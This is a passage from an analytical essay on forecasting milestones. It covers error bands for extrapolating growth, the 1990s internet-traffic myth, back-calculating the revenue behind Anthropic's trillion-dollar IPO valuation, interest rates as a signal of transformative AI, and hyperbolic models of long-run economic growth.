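The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same m growth rates, so the multiplier for a 95 percent band is larger than the usual 1.96. It comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. As an illustration, take six quarterly growth rates with a standard deviation of 0.35 and forecast four quarters ahead:

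√(4 + 16/6) = 2.58

2.57 × 0.35 × 2.58 = 2.32

e^2.32 = 10.2

The band is thus about a factor of ten either way. If the central forecast is $200 billion, the band runs from $20 billion to $2 trillion. With 1.96 in place of 2.57, the factor would be about six. The next table gives the factor for other horizons, for a record twice as long, and for Anthropic's actual standard deviation.

| Quarters ahead | Six growth rates, s = 0.35 | Twelve growth rates, s = 0.35 | Six growth rates, s = 0.22 (Anthropic) |
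|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 49 | 17 | 12 |

Applied to Anthropic, the method gives a central forecast of about $860 billion of annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2027, with a band from about $200 billion to $3.8 trillion. That implies a 40 percent chance of passing a trillion dollars by then, which is hard to believe. The forecast assumes that revenue will keep growing at its six-quarter average of 89 percent a quarter, but it grew 47 percent in the latest quarter. Although the band is very wide, it accounts for uncertainty about a constant average growth rate but not for market saturation.

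### How the formula did in hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible year, using only the five most recent growth rates each time. With horizons of up to 20 years, this gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by its predicted size so that they could test volatile technologies, such as computer memory, together with steady ones, such as milk. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

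They attributed the gap to autocorrelation: a year of fast improvement tends to follow another one. Their extended model adds a share θ of each period's shock to the next period. In the formula, the term τ + τ²/m then becomes

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. In the illustration above, it raises the term from 6.7 to 10.8 and widens the band from a factor of 10 to about 19. The corrected formula is only approximate for so few growth rates. Company revenue may need a similar correction, because sales growth also persists somewhat.

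Farmer and Lafond chose an autocorrelation value of 0.63 because it reproduced the errors. Averaging the technologies' own values directly gave only 0.25. The higher figure may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as changes in the underlying trend. This hardly matters for setting an error band, as long as those faults are as common in the new case as in the old ones.

The method can produce useful forecasts when the record is long. Solar panel costs fell about 10 percent a year across 33 yearly changes, with a standard deviation of 0.15. From these figures, Farmer and Lafond calculated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

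### Why revenue may be less steady than costs

A technology's cost falls as engineers learn to make it better, and they rarely forget what they have learned. A company's revenue can fall because a customer switches to a competitor, but the switch leaves the industry's total unchanged, so figures for a whole technology average out much of the volatility of individual companies. Revenue also combines price and quantity, and it depends on accounting rules, as OpenAI's gross and net figures show.

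Case selection also makes the cost record look steadier. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster who picks a fast-growing company doesn't know whether it will pass the same test ten years later.

Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly standard deviation was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Many chemicals improved by 5 to 10 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about the same size. DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, had a logarithmic rate of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Nobody knows whether the relation holds for revenue, and AI developers are growing far faster than anything in the sample,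 but it is still a reason to distrust a narrow error band around very fast growth.

There is little direct evidence on whether revenue is less regular than physical measures of use. Coffman and Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, give some support for the idea in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). They studied the amount of data the internet carried partly because they found it more regular than revenue. Even so, one of the most expensive forecasting errors on record was about the growth of internet traffic.

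### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, executives, officials and investors widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the traffic on American backbones, the main long-distance links. The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
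|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | |
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3.0 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Internet traffic doubled about once a year before 1995 and after 1996. During 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public, it grew about 90-fold, doubling every 112 days. The famous figure was therefore roughly right for those two years, but people kept using it for years afterward.

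In April 1998, the US Department of Commerce wrote in *Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days", and AP reported this as a government finding. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, the department took the number from a white paper by the software company Inktomi, whose data stopped in 1996. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the white paper's claim to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, the internet arm of the telephone company WorldCom. In another message to the list, Odlyzko pointed out that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about UUNET's network.

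Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error in the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that this rate, sustained from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times. Each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems limited to 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet the head of the network builder Level 3 was still citing the claim to financial analysts in late 2000.

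Many engineers knew the claim was false. The veterans who answered Odlyzko on the mailing list had been sure of it by the late 1990s, because they could see the traffic passing between networks. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues. Others found the story useful, since requests for new equipment get little scrutiny when demand is growing so fast. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko told managers at AT&T's internet service that total traffic was only doubling each year. Their own traffic was growing fourfold, so they were gaining market share, but many still seemed disappointed.

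Network companies spent $50 billion or more on fibre-optic cable in a few years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002). In 2000, ten of the largest American networks had about 40 strands in service and 570 unused. The upfront price of a standard connection between New York and London fell from about $14 million in 1997 to $350,000 in 2002. Global Crossing and several other builders collapsed. Gerald Faulhaber, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Knowledge at Wharton that people had laid fibre because they believed forecasts that internet traffic would double every three months.

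The false growth rate was only one reason so much fiber went unused. Better equipment also greatly increased what each strand could carry, and too many companies built along the same routes. Counting dark strands overstates the waste, because a dark strand can't carry anything until its owner adds equipment at the ends, as carriers argued in Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

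A longer record would have helped a forecaster at the end of 1996. Extending the growth rate of 1995 and 1996 for four more years gives nearly 13 million terabytes of traffic a month, several hundred times too much. Using the average growth rate for all six years since 1990 gives about 200,000 terabytes, which is six to ten times too high. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an error band around the lower forecast that extends by a factor of roughly 200 in either direction, and the true figure falls inside it. That band is too wide for planning a network, but an investor who saw it would have known how unreliable the forecast was.

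### Checking a forecast

A forecaster can do most of this testing in an afternoon with a spreadsheet. For a forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2027, the testing would go roughly as follows.

1. Vary the start date. Averaging growth from the first quarter of 2025 gives the forecast of $860 billion, and starting from the last quarter of that year gives $1.1 trillion.
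2. Vary the form of the curve, with at least one that flattens. The shrinking-growth curve gives only $90 billion.
3. Vary the data source, and trace each figure to whoever first measured it. Anthropic's claimed run rates from July to October 2026 give about $160 billion.
4. Hindcast each version from every date the record allows, at the horizon of the real forecast. If the errors are larger than the calculated band, widen the band to match.
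5. Report the spread along with the central forecast, including any version in which the milestone never arrives. For a trillion dollars of annualized revenue, these versions give dates from 2027 to never, and an average of them would be meaningless.

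## From revenue to a trillion-dollar valuation

Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars on its first day of trading, although its revenue over the previous twelve months was only about $35 billion. Investors buy shares for the profits they expect a company to make later, so its valuation can reach a milestone years before its revenue does. They discount those profits because they value future money less than money today. If they require a return of 10 percent a year, $100 of profit in five years is worth $62 to them now.

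### Working back from the price

To see how much revenue a valuation depends on, a forecaster can run the sum backwards. Suppose investors value a company at V and require a return of r a year. After n years it must be worth V × (1 + r)^n, assuming that it pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If its price is then k times its yearly profit, and profit is a share m of revenue, it needs yearly revenue of

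R = V × (1 + r)^n / (k × m)

Take $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation at its offer price, with a required return of 10 percent, a profit margin of 30 percent and a price of 25 times earnings after five years. The $1.5 trillion has to grow to $2.42 trillion. At 25 times earnings, that takes $96.6 billion of profit, and at a 30 percent margin it takes about $322 billion of revenue. Changing the assumptions gives:

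| Assumptions | Revenue needed ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| As above | 322 |
| Required return of 15% | 402 |
| Profit margin of 15% | 644 |
| Price of 15 times earnings | 537 |
| Price of 40 times earnings | 201 |
| Ten years instead of five | 519 |
| 3% more shares issued every year | 373 |
| 15% return, 15% margin and 15 times earnings together | 1,341 |

The margin is especially hard to judge, because Anthropic still made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

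Revenue has to grow 56 percent a year to get from $35 billion to $322 billion in five years. It has to grow only 32 percent a year if it starts from the $81 billion run rate of late October. If revenue grew 30 percent a year after that, it would reach a trillion dollars in early 2036, more than nine years after the valuation did.

### What the analysts assumed

*Anthropic IPO*, by the investment research firm Morningstar, puts the company's fair value at $92 a share, or about $1.7 trillion. Morningstar expects revenue to grow 47 percent a year for five years, to almost $360 billion in 2031. With a 10 percent return and a 30 percent margin, the formula above gives a price of 25 times earnings from those figures, so this simple calculation comes very close to a professional estimate.

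Morningstar's range is wide:

| Case | Value per share | Valuation | Revenue growth per year | Price relative to 2027 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | $25 | $500 billion | 22% | 6 times |
| Base | $92 | $1.7 trillion | 47% | 13 times |
| Bull | $188 | $3.4 trillion | Over 60% | 26 times |

The base and bull cases both imply 2027 sales of about $131 billion, so the difference of $96 a share comes entirely from their assumptions about later years. Results over the next year may therefore do little to show which case is right.

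Other analysts disagree about margins as well as revenue. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German round-up of price targets, New Street Research expects about $500 billion of revenue in 2030 but an operating margin only in the mid-teens, and has a target of $105. Needham thinks a margin above 35 percent is possible in the long run and has a target of $150.

In August, New York University professor Aswath Damodaran estimated that a $2 trillion valuation would need about $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue within ten years, or nearly $2 trillion if it took fifteen, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Says AI Has Reached Its ‘Bar Mitzvah Moment’*. The formula above gives only $692 billion for ten years. His figures imply a price of about 14 times operating profit (profit before tax), a much lower multiple than the formula uses.

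In October, Damodaran (2026) published his full valuation of Anthropic in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*. He valued the company at $1.475 trillion, even though he noted that five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue and that companies might cut their AI spending in a recession. NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* lists his main assumptions as $1 trillion of revenue by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5 percent and a required return of 9.74 percent. His forecasts of 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best (Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion*), and his estimates of the company's value range from minus $373 billion to over $4 trillion (e15's *Koupit IPO Anthropic?*). He later lowered his valuation to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share.

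Many readers objected that a discount rate of 9.74 percent was too low for such a risky company. Damodaran replied that they should argue about the business instead of the discount rate. Whether he is right depends on how long the higher rate lasts. Raising the rate to 12 percent for ten years lowers the estimated value by about 18 percent. Keeping it there forever, with profits growing 4 percent a year after the tenth year, lowers the estimated value by about 41 percent.

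Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects the whole exercise. He argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can say what the AI industry will look like in five years. This is a good reason to distrust any single estimate. The objection applies less to the backward sum, which only shows what a buyer at a given price has to believe, rather than estimating the true value.

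### From $61.5 billion to the offer price

Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). Between the September and February rounds, an investment by Microsoft and Nvidia valued it at $350 billion (Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI ‘circularity’ concerns* (2025)). The next table compares these valuations with four times revenue in the latest completed quarter. For the listing, it uses the fully diluted valuation, which is closer to how the private rounds seem to have counted shares.

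| Date | Valuation ($ billion) | Annualized revenue ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 183 | 3.1 | 58 |
| November 2025 | 350 | 5.5 | 63 |
| February 2026 | 380 | 8.2 | 47 |
| May 2026 | 965 | 18.9 | 51 |
| November 2026, at the offer price | 1,500 | 67.8 | 22 |

Between May and November, annualized revenue grew 3.6-fold but the valuation grew only about 1.6-fold. This is partly because investors in May probably knew revenue was surging, while by November quarterly growth had slowed from 144 to 47 percent. A forecaster who had predicted the revenue perfectly and kept the ratio of valuation to revenue at 51 would have expected a valuation of about $3.5 trillion. The ratio tends to fall as growth slows, so forecasters can't just multiply a revenue forecast by today's ratio.

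Some of Anthropic's backers were too optimistic in August, when they expected it to list at $2 trillion or more (Gerut, 2026, citing the Financial Times). By early November, some institutional investors were recommending a valuation of $1.5 to $1.6 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View*. Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then sold shares at $83.

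### The first eleven days of trading

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell for most of the next week. They then rose by almost three-quarters from their low.

| Date | Price | Value of outstanding shares ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | 1.10 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | 1.46 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 1.27 |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | 1.00 |
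| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 1.08 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | 0.98 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | 1.60 |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 | 1.66 |

Anthropic's lowest market value on 24 November was $999.5 billion, just under the trillion-dollar milestone, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures in Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low for 25 November. Finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie im Höhenflug* (2026) gives the close on 3 December, and *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* gives the close on 4 December.

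Little of this movement came from news about Anthropic's revenue. The fall coincided with a sell-off in technology shares, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* points to worries about data-centre costs and rising interest rates. An early fall below the offer price isn't unusual. SpaceX fell below its offer price after about a month, and Facebook did so after two days in 2012.

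Anthropic met the example question's condition of ten consecutive closes above $1 trillion on 3 December, its tenth day of trading. CNA reports that the shares rose for six sessions in a row after closing at $81.91 on 24 November, so that close was the lowest, and it still valued the company above $1 trillion, although the value had twice dipped below that level during the day.

Anthropic was the third company to debut at a valuation of over a trillion dollars, after Saudi Aramco and SpaceX, and the second to do so on an American exchange. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, listed in Riyadh in December 2019 at 32 riyals a share, which valued its 200 billion shares at 6.4 trillion riyals, or about $1.7 trillion. AFP's article in Gulf News, *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*, wrongly calls Anthropic the second, after SpaceX. It mentions Aramco's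 listing but gives only the $25.6 billion Aramco raised.

### Touching a line and staying above it

People usually date a valuation milestone by the first time the price crosses the threshold. A volatile price can cross it and then fall back, so forecasters have to distinguish crossing the threshold at some point in the forecast period from being above it on the last day.

If the logarithm of the price has no trend, the price is twice as likely to touch the trillion-dollar line before the deadline as to be above it at the deadline. A path that starts below the line must touch it to end above it. After touching the line, a path is equally likely to end above or below it, so half the paths that touch it end above. Mathematicians call this the reflection principle.

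Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its share price has a yearly volatility of 60 percent, meaning that the logarithm of the price has a standard deviation of 0.60 after a year. To reach a trillion dollars, the logarithm must rise by ln 2, or 0.693, which is 1.155 standard deviations. On a bell curve, the chance of ending the year at least that high is about 12 percent. The chance of reaching a trillion dollars at some point during the year is about 25 percent.

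Both chances rise with a longer deadline. Over three years, the same company has a 50 percent chance of reaching $1 trillion at some point and a 25 percent chance of ending above it. A company that starts at $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May, has a 95 percent chance of reaching $1 trillion within a year, so predicting in May that Anthropic would do so took little insight into AI.

The assumption of no trend in the logarithm of the price is generous. At this volatility, it implies that the price rises about 20 percent a year on average, because large gains outweigh equally likely losses. If the expected gain is zero, the chances for the $500 billion company fall to 17 and 7 percent. Requiring ten consecutive closes lowers the 17 percent figure further.

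### Why uncertainty about growth raises prices

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), the finance economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that a company's value rises with uncertainty about its average future growth. Because growth compounds, a company gains more value if it grows faster than expected than it loses if it grows slower by the same amount. High valuations of young technology companies can therefore be rational.

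Morningstar's cases show how uncertainty about growth raises expected revenue. Suppose Anthropic's revenue is equally likely to grow 60 percent or 22 percent a year for five years. It would reach either 10.5 or 2.7 times its starting level, for an average of 6.6 times. If it were certain to grow at the midpoint of 41 percent a year, it would reach only 5.6 times its starting level. Expected revenue is 18 percent higher in the uncertain case, although the average growth rate is the same.

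The gain increases quickly over longer periods. If yearly logarithmic growth averaged over T years has a standard deviation of s, with a bell-curve distribution, uncertainty multiplies expected revenue by

e^(s² × T² / 2)

With T = 10, the factor is 1.65 when s = 0.10 and 7.4 when s = 0.20. Limited liability adds a little more, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid. In Damodaran's worst case, the company is worth minus $373 billion, but its shares are worth zero.

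Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify Nasdaq prices at their peak in March 2000 and judged that amount high but plausible. The same uncertainty could also explain why those shares were unusually volatile. The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure this uncertainty directly, and a factor that rises from 1.65 to 7.4 when s doubles can be used to justify almost any price.

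Their argument still matters for forecasting. A company can reach a trillion-dollar valuation partly because investors know so little about its growth. As they learn more, that part of the value disappears, even if growth turns out average.

Their *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) adds a second reason for prices to rise and then fall. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only the companies that make it, and investors can spread that risk. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, nobody can avoid the risk, so investors demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. Prices then rise and fall as in a bubble, which people can recognise only afterwards. Pástor and Veronesi found support for this in American railways before 1861 and in the internet boom.

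### The railway mania and the dot-com years

British railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then fell by about two-thirds by 1850. The network about tripled in length between 1843 and 1850, and railways went on to carry most of the country's long-distance traffic. But new lines cost more than planned and competed with existing ones, so dividends fell.

Historians disagree about how foolish the investors were. In *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010), Odlyzko argues that reliable figures available at the time showed too little demand for the planned lines to earn the expected profits. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), Gareth Campbell finds that investors priced near-term dividends reasonably well but failed to look further ahead. The mistake Campbell describes seems closer to the danger for AI, where most of the value also lies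 beyond the years that anyone can forecast well.

The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that carried internet traffic, was worth about $550 billion at its peak, on yearly revenue of about $19 billion. Under the same assumptions as for Anthropic, Cisco needed $118 billion of revenue in 2005 to justify that valuation. It took in about $25 billion that year, and $57 billion in 2025. Internet traffic had meanwhile grown enormously, so an investor who correctly predicted that growth could still have badly overvalued Cisco.

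Cisco, at 29 times sales, was cheaper than Anthropic, whose offer price was about 40 times trailing sales, but Anthropic was growing far faster. Damodaran thinks an AI crash could do more damage than the dot-com crash because AI companies need expensive physical infrastructure and finance much of it with debt (The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder*).

### Expected profit and capability

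A high valuation is fairly good evidence that investors expect large profits, at least in some scenarios, but much weaker evidence about what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do.

A $1.5 trillion valuation doesn't require AI to transform the economy. The $322 billion of revenue in the first example is about 0.3 percent of today's world output, and good programming tools and office software could bring in that much.

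Profit also depends on competition. If several developers offer equally capable systems, or customers can run a free model that is almost as good, prices fall and most of the benefit goes to users. A very capable AI industry could then be worth less than a mediocre monopoly. Costs also rise with use. According to The Decoder, Damodaran compares AI developers to Spotify, which pays for every song streamed, because each use of a model takes computing power.

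Valuations at the top of the range are better evidence of how capable investors expect AI to become. A trillion dollars of revenue for one developer is hard to reach from software budgets alone, so investors who count on it presumably expect AI to do work that companies now pay employees for. But the share price alone doesn't show whether a $1.5 trillion valuation means that investors think this is likely or that they see a small chance of something much bigger.

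Prices also fluctuate too much for small changes to be informative. Anthropic's price rose 74 percent in seven trading days, from its low on 25 November to its high on 4 December, but people's estimates of what Claude could do did not rise nearly as much.

### Real interest rates as a second signal

Share prices are also an imperfect guide to transformative AI because faster economic growth raises expected profits but also tends to raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

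Their argument covers good and bad outcomes. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason too. If people save less and try to borrow more, real interest rates rise. In the standard model, the rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 1 percent, γ = 1, no risk of extinction and growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If growth were 30 percent, the real rate would be 31 percent.

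Chow and colleagues also found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real interest rates. In a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, they had concluded from low real rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. Real rates have an advantage over Anthropic's share price as a signal because they don't depend on which company wins or how much of the benefit it keeps.

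The conclusion is too strong if investors see transformative AI as possible but unlikely. Suppose they expect ordinary growth of 2 percent, but see a 20 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent after ten years. If it does, the payout from a thirty-year bond will be worth almost nothing to its owner, who will already be rich. That possibility lowers the bond's price today by about 20 percent, which raises its yearly rate by only 0.7 percentage points, from 3.0 to 3.7 percent. If investors were certain of the jump, the rate would be about 22 percent. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but poor evidence that they rule it out.

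Another objection is that people who expect advanced AI may save more, which would push interest rates down. Workers may save because they expect AI to take their jobs, and others may save because they expect money to buy something new and valuable later, such as a much longer life. The historical link between growth and interest rates is also disputed, and *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (Hamilton et al., 2016) found only a weak one for short-term real rates.

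Interest rates may also stay wrong if too few investors bet against them. An investor who expects transformative AI can bet on it by borrowing at a fixed rate or selling long-term bonds short, but may have to pay interest for many years before others agree. Chow and colleagues answer that the investor profits as soon as other investors start to agree, well before the technology arrives, but this helps only if they do so early enough.

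The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5 percent in early 2023 to about 2.5 percent in 2025. In the simple model, the yield would rise by one percentage point if investors went from ignoring the fast-growth scenario to giving it a 26 percent chance. But heavy government borrowing and central banks' sales of bonds could produce the same rise, so the yield alone doesn't show how much of it, if any, came from AI.

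## What centuries of economic growth can show

The interest-rate calculation allowed for growth to jump from 2 to 30 percent a year. Modern statistics show no such jump. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. People who take such a jump seriously usually point to a much longer record. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that the world economy first grew by more than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3 percent around 1400 and by more than 3 percent shortly after 1900.

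Annual economic growth took over six thousand years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and about five hundred more to reach 3 percent. History therefore offers a precedent for accelerating growth as well as for constant growth. Extending the acceleration gives 30 percent growth within a few decades. Which precedent to follow depends on what made growth speed up and whether that cause still operates.

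### Growth that rises with size

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If Y is world output, the model is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

To solve the equation, take the quantity Y^(−b), which shrinks as output grows. Its rate of change is −bY^(−b−1) × dY/dt, which simplifies to −ab, a constant. It starts at Y₀^(−b) and falls by ab every year, so it reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after

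1 / (abY₀^b) years

Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate, the time until output becomes infinite is 1 / (b × today's growth rate). With b = 1, an economy that grows 1 percent a year today would reach infinite output in 100 years. Its first doubling would take 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a century.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They presumably meant the date as a joke. About 8.3 billion people were alive when that date passed, six days before Anthropic's listing. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

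### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation for the acceleration comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Everyone can use an invention at once, so an invention costs no more to make for a billion people than for a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to population P:

growth rate of technology = cP

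Kremer also assumes that, for most of history, population grew until people were living near subsistence, so better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. The growth rate of population is then

cP / (1 − α)

where α measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. This is the hyperbolic model with b = 1.

Kremer tested the model on 37 estimates of world population going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts. The last column of the table applies that slope to each year's population, and the last row extends the calculation to 2026.

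| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year afterwards | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2026 | about 8,300 | under 1% | 4.3% |

A separate test used regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. Larger regions could feed more people, so they should have developed technology faster. When Europeans arrived around 1500, the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by land area. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. Kremer calculates that the chance of this order would be 1 in 120 if population made no difference. But these are only five cases,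 and larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals suitable for farming.

Kremer's explanation is consistent with the line's failure after 1980. In the fuller version of the model, incomes rise gradually, and people with higher incomes eventually have fewer children. Population growth then slows, and extra output no longer produces extra inventors.

### Roodman's fitted date

An economy can also invest its output in machines, education and research. Roodman gives an example that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles labour, capital and skills, which doubles output. Research doubles technology, and output doubles again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so every input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36.

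*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a hyperbolic model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, the growth rate rises with output to the power b, which Roodman estimated at 0.55. The model also includes random shocks with lasting effects, so a plague or war can delay everything that follows. The fitted model gave odds of about 1 in 10^69 that output would never become infinite, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for output becoming infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

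Other choices of data give other dates:

| Data | Median date of infinite output or population |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| The economist Brad De Long's output estimates since 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| World output since one million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since one million BC, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
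| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Adding the 19 years of data after 2000 made the preferred date 16 years later. The date receded almost as fast as time passed, which suggests that the economy no longer follows the curve. Under the formula for the time to infinity, with b = 0.55 and 28 years to go, growth in 2019 should have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent. World output had taken 19 years to double, an average of 3.7 percent a year.

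The projected date also depends on which era's growth is extrapolated. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that extrapolating growth from the years 0 to 500 reaches infinity sometime between 1700 and 2000, while extrapolating growth from 500 to 1000 reaches it around 2100.

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. The model leaves out the limited supply of energy and the time inventions take to spread. It also fits some periods badly. When Roodman forecast each date using only earlier data, output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low after 1990. When natural resources were added to a related model, it predicted a collapse instead of explosive growth. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that AI is the most likely cause of another growth explosion if one comes.

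### Hanson's growth eras

The same history also fits a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in a paper first written in 1998 and revised in 2000. The May 2000 version, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimates these doubling times for world output:

| Era | Doubling time | When it became the larger part of the economy |
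|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry is late because the formula allows gradual transitions. In 2000 the economy was doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson took to mean that the transition to industry was still under way. In the fitted model, growth in 2020 is about 5.5 percent a year, halfway between the farming and industrial rates. Actual growth of less than 4 percent is evidence against the estimated industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, much as it is against Roodman's curve.

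The economy grew about 250 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and about 140 times as fast again in the industrial era. Hanson applied similar ratios to industrial growth, along with a rougher one from the growth of animal brains, and got a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks for a next era. The final version's abstract gives the doubling time as "days, not years". Hanson says this would be too fantastic to take seriously, except that a similar forecast before farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic.

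The timing of the next jump in growth is much less certain. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming era, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings another way gives 2067 or 2075. Counting years instead gives two jumps in about 10,000 years, or a 2 percent chance of another per century. We can't tell from the historical record which way of counting is right, and two past transitions are very few for estimating when a third will come.

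### The years before a speed-up

Under the hyperbolic model, people would have decades of warning before growth became very fast. With b = 0.55, an economy growing 3 percent a year would reach 6 percent after 30 years, 12 percent after 45 and 30 percent after about 55. Output would double over a four-year period well before it first doubled within a single year, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano has predicted.

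Overall growth statistics give almost no warning of a new era in Hanson's account. In one example, the new era first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when growth is only 6 percent above its previous rate, for instance 3.2 percent instead of 3.0. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

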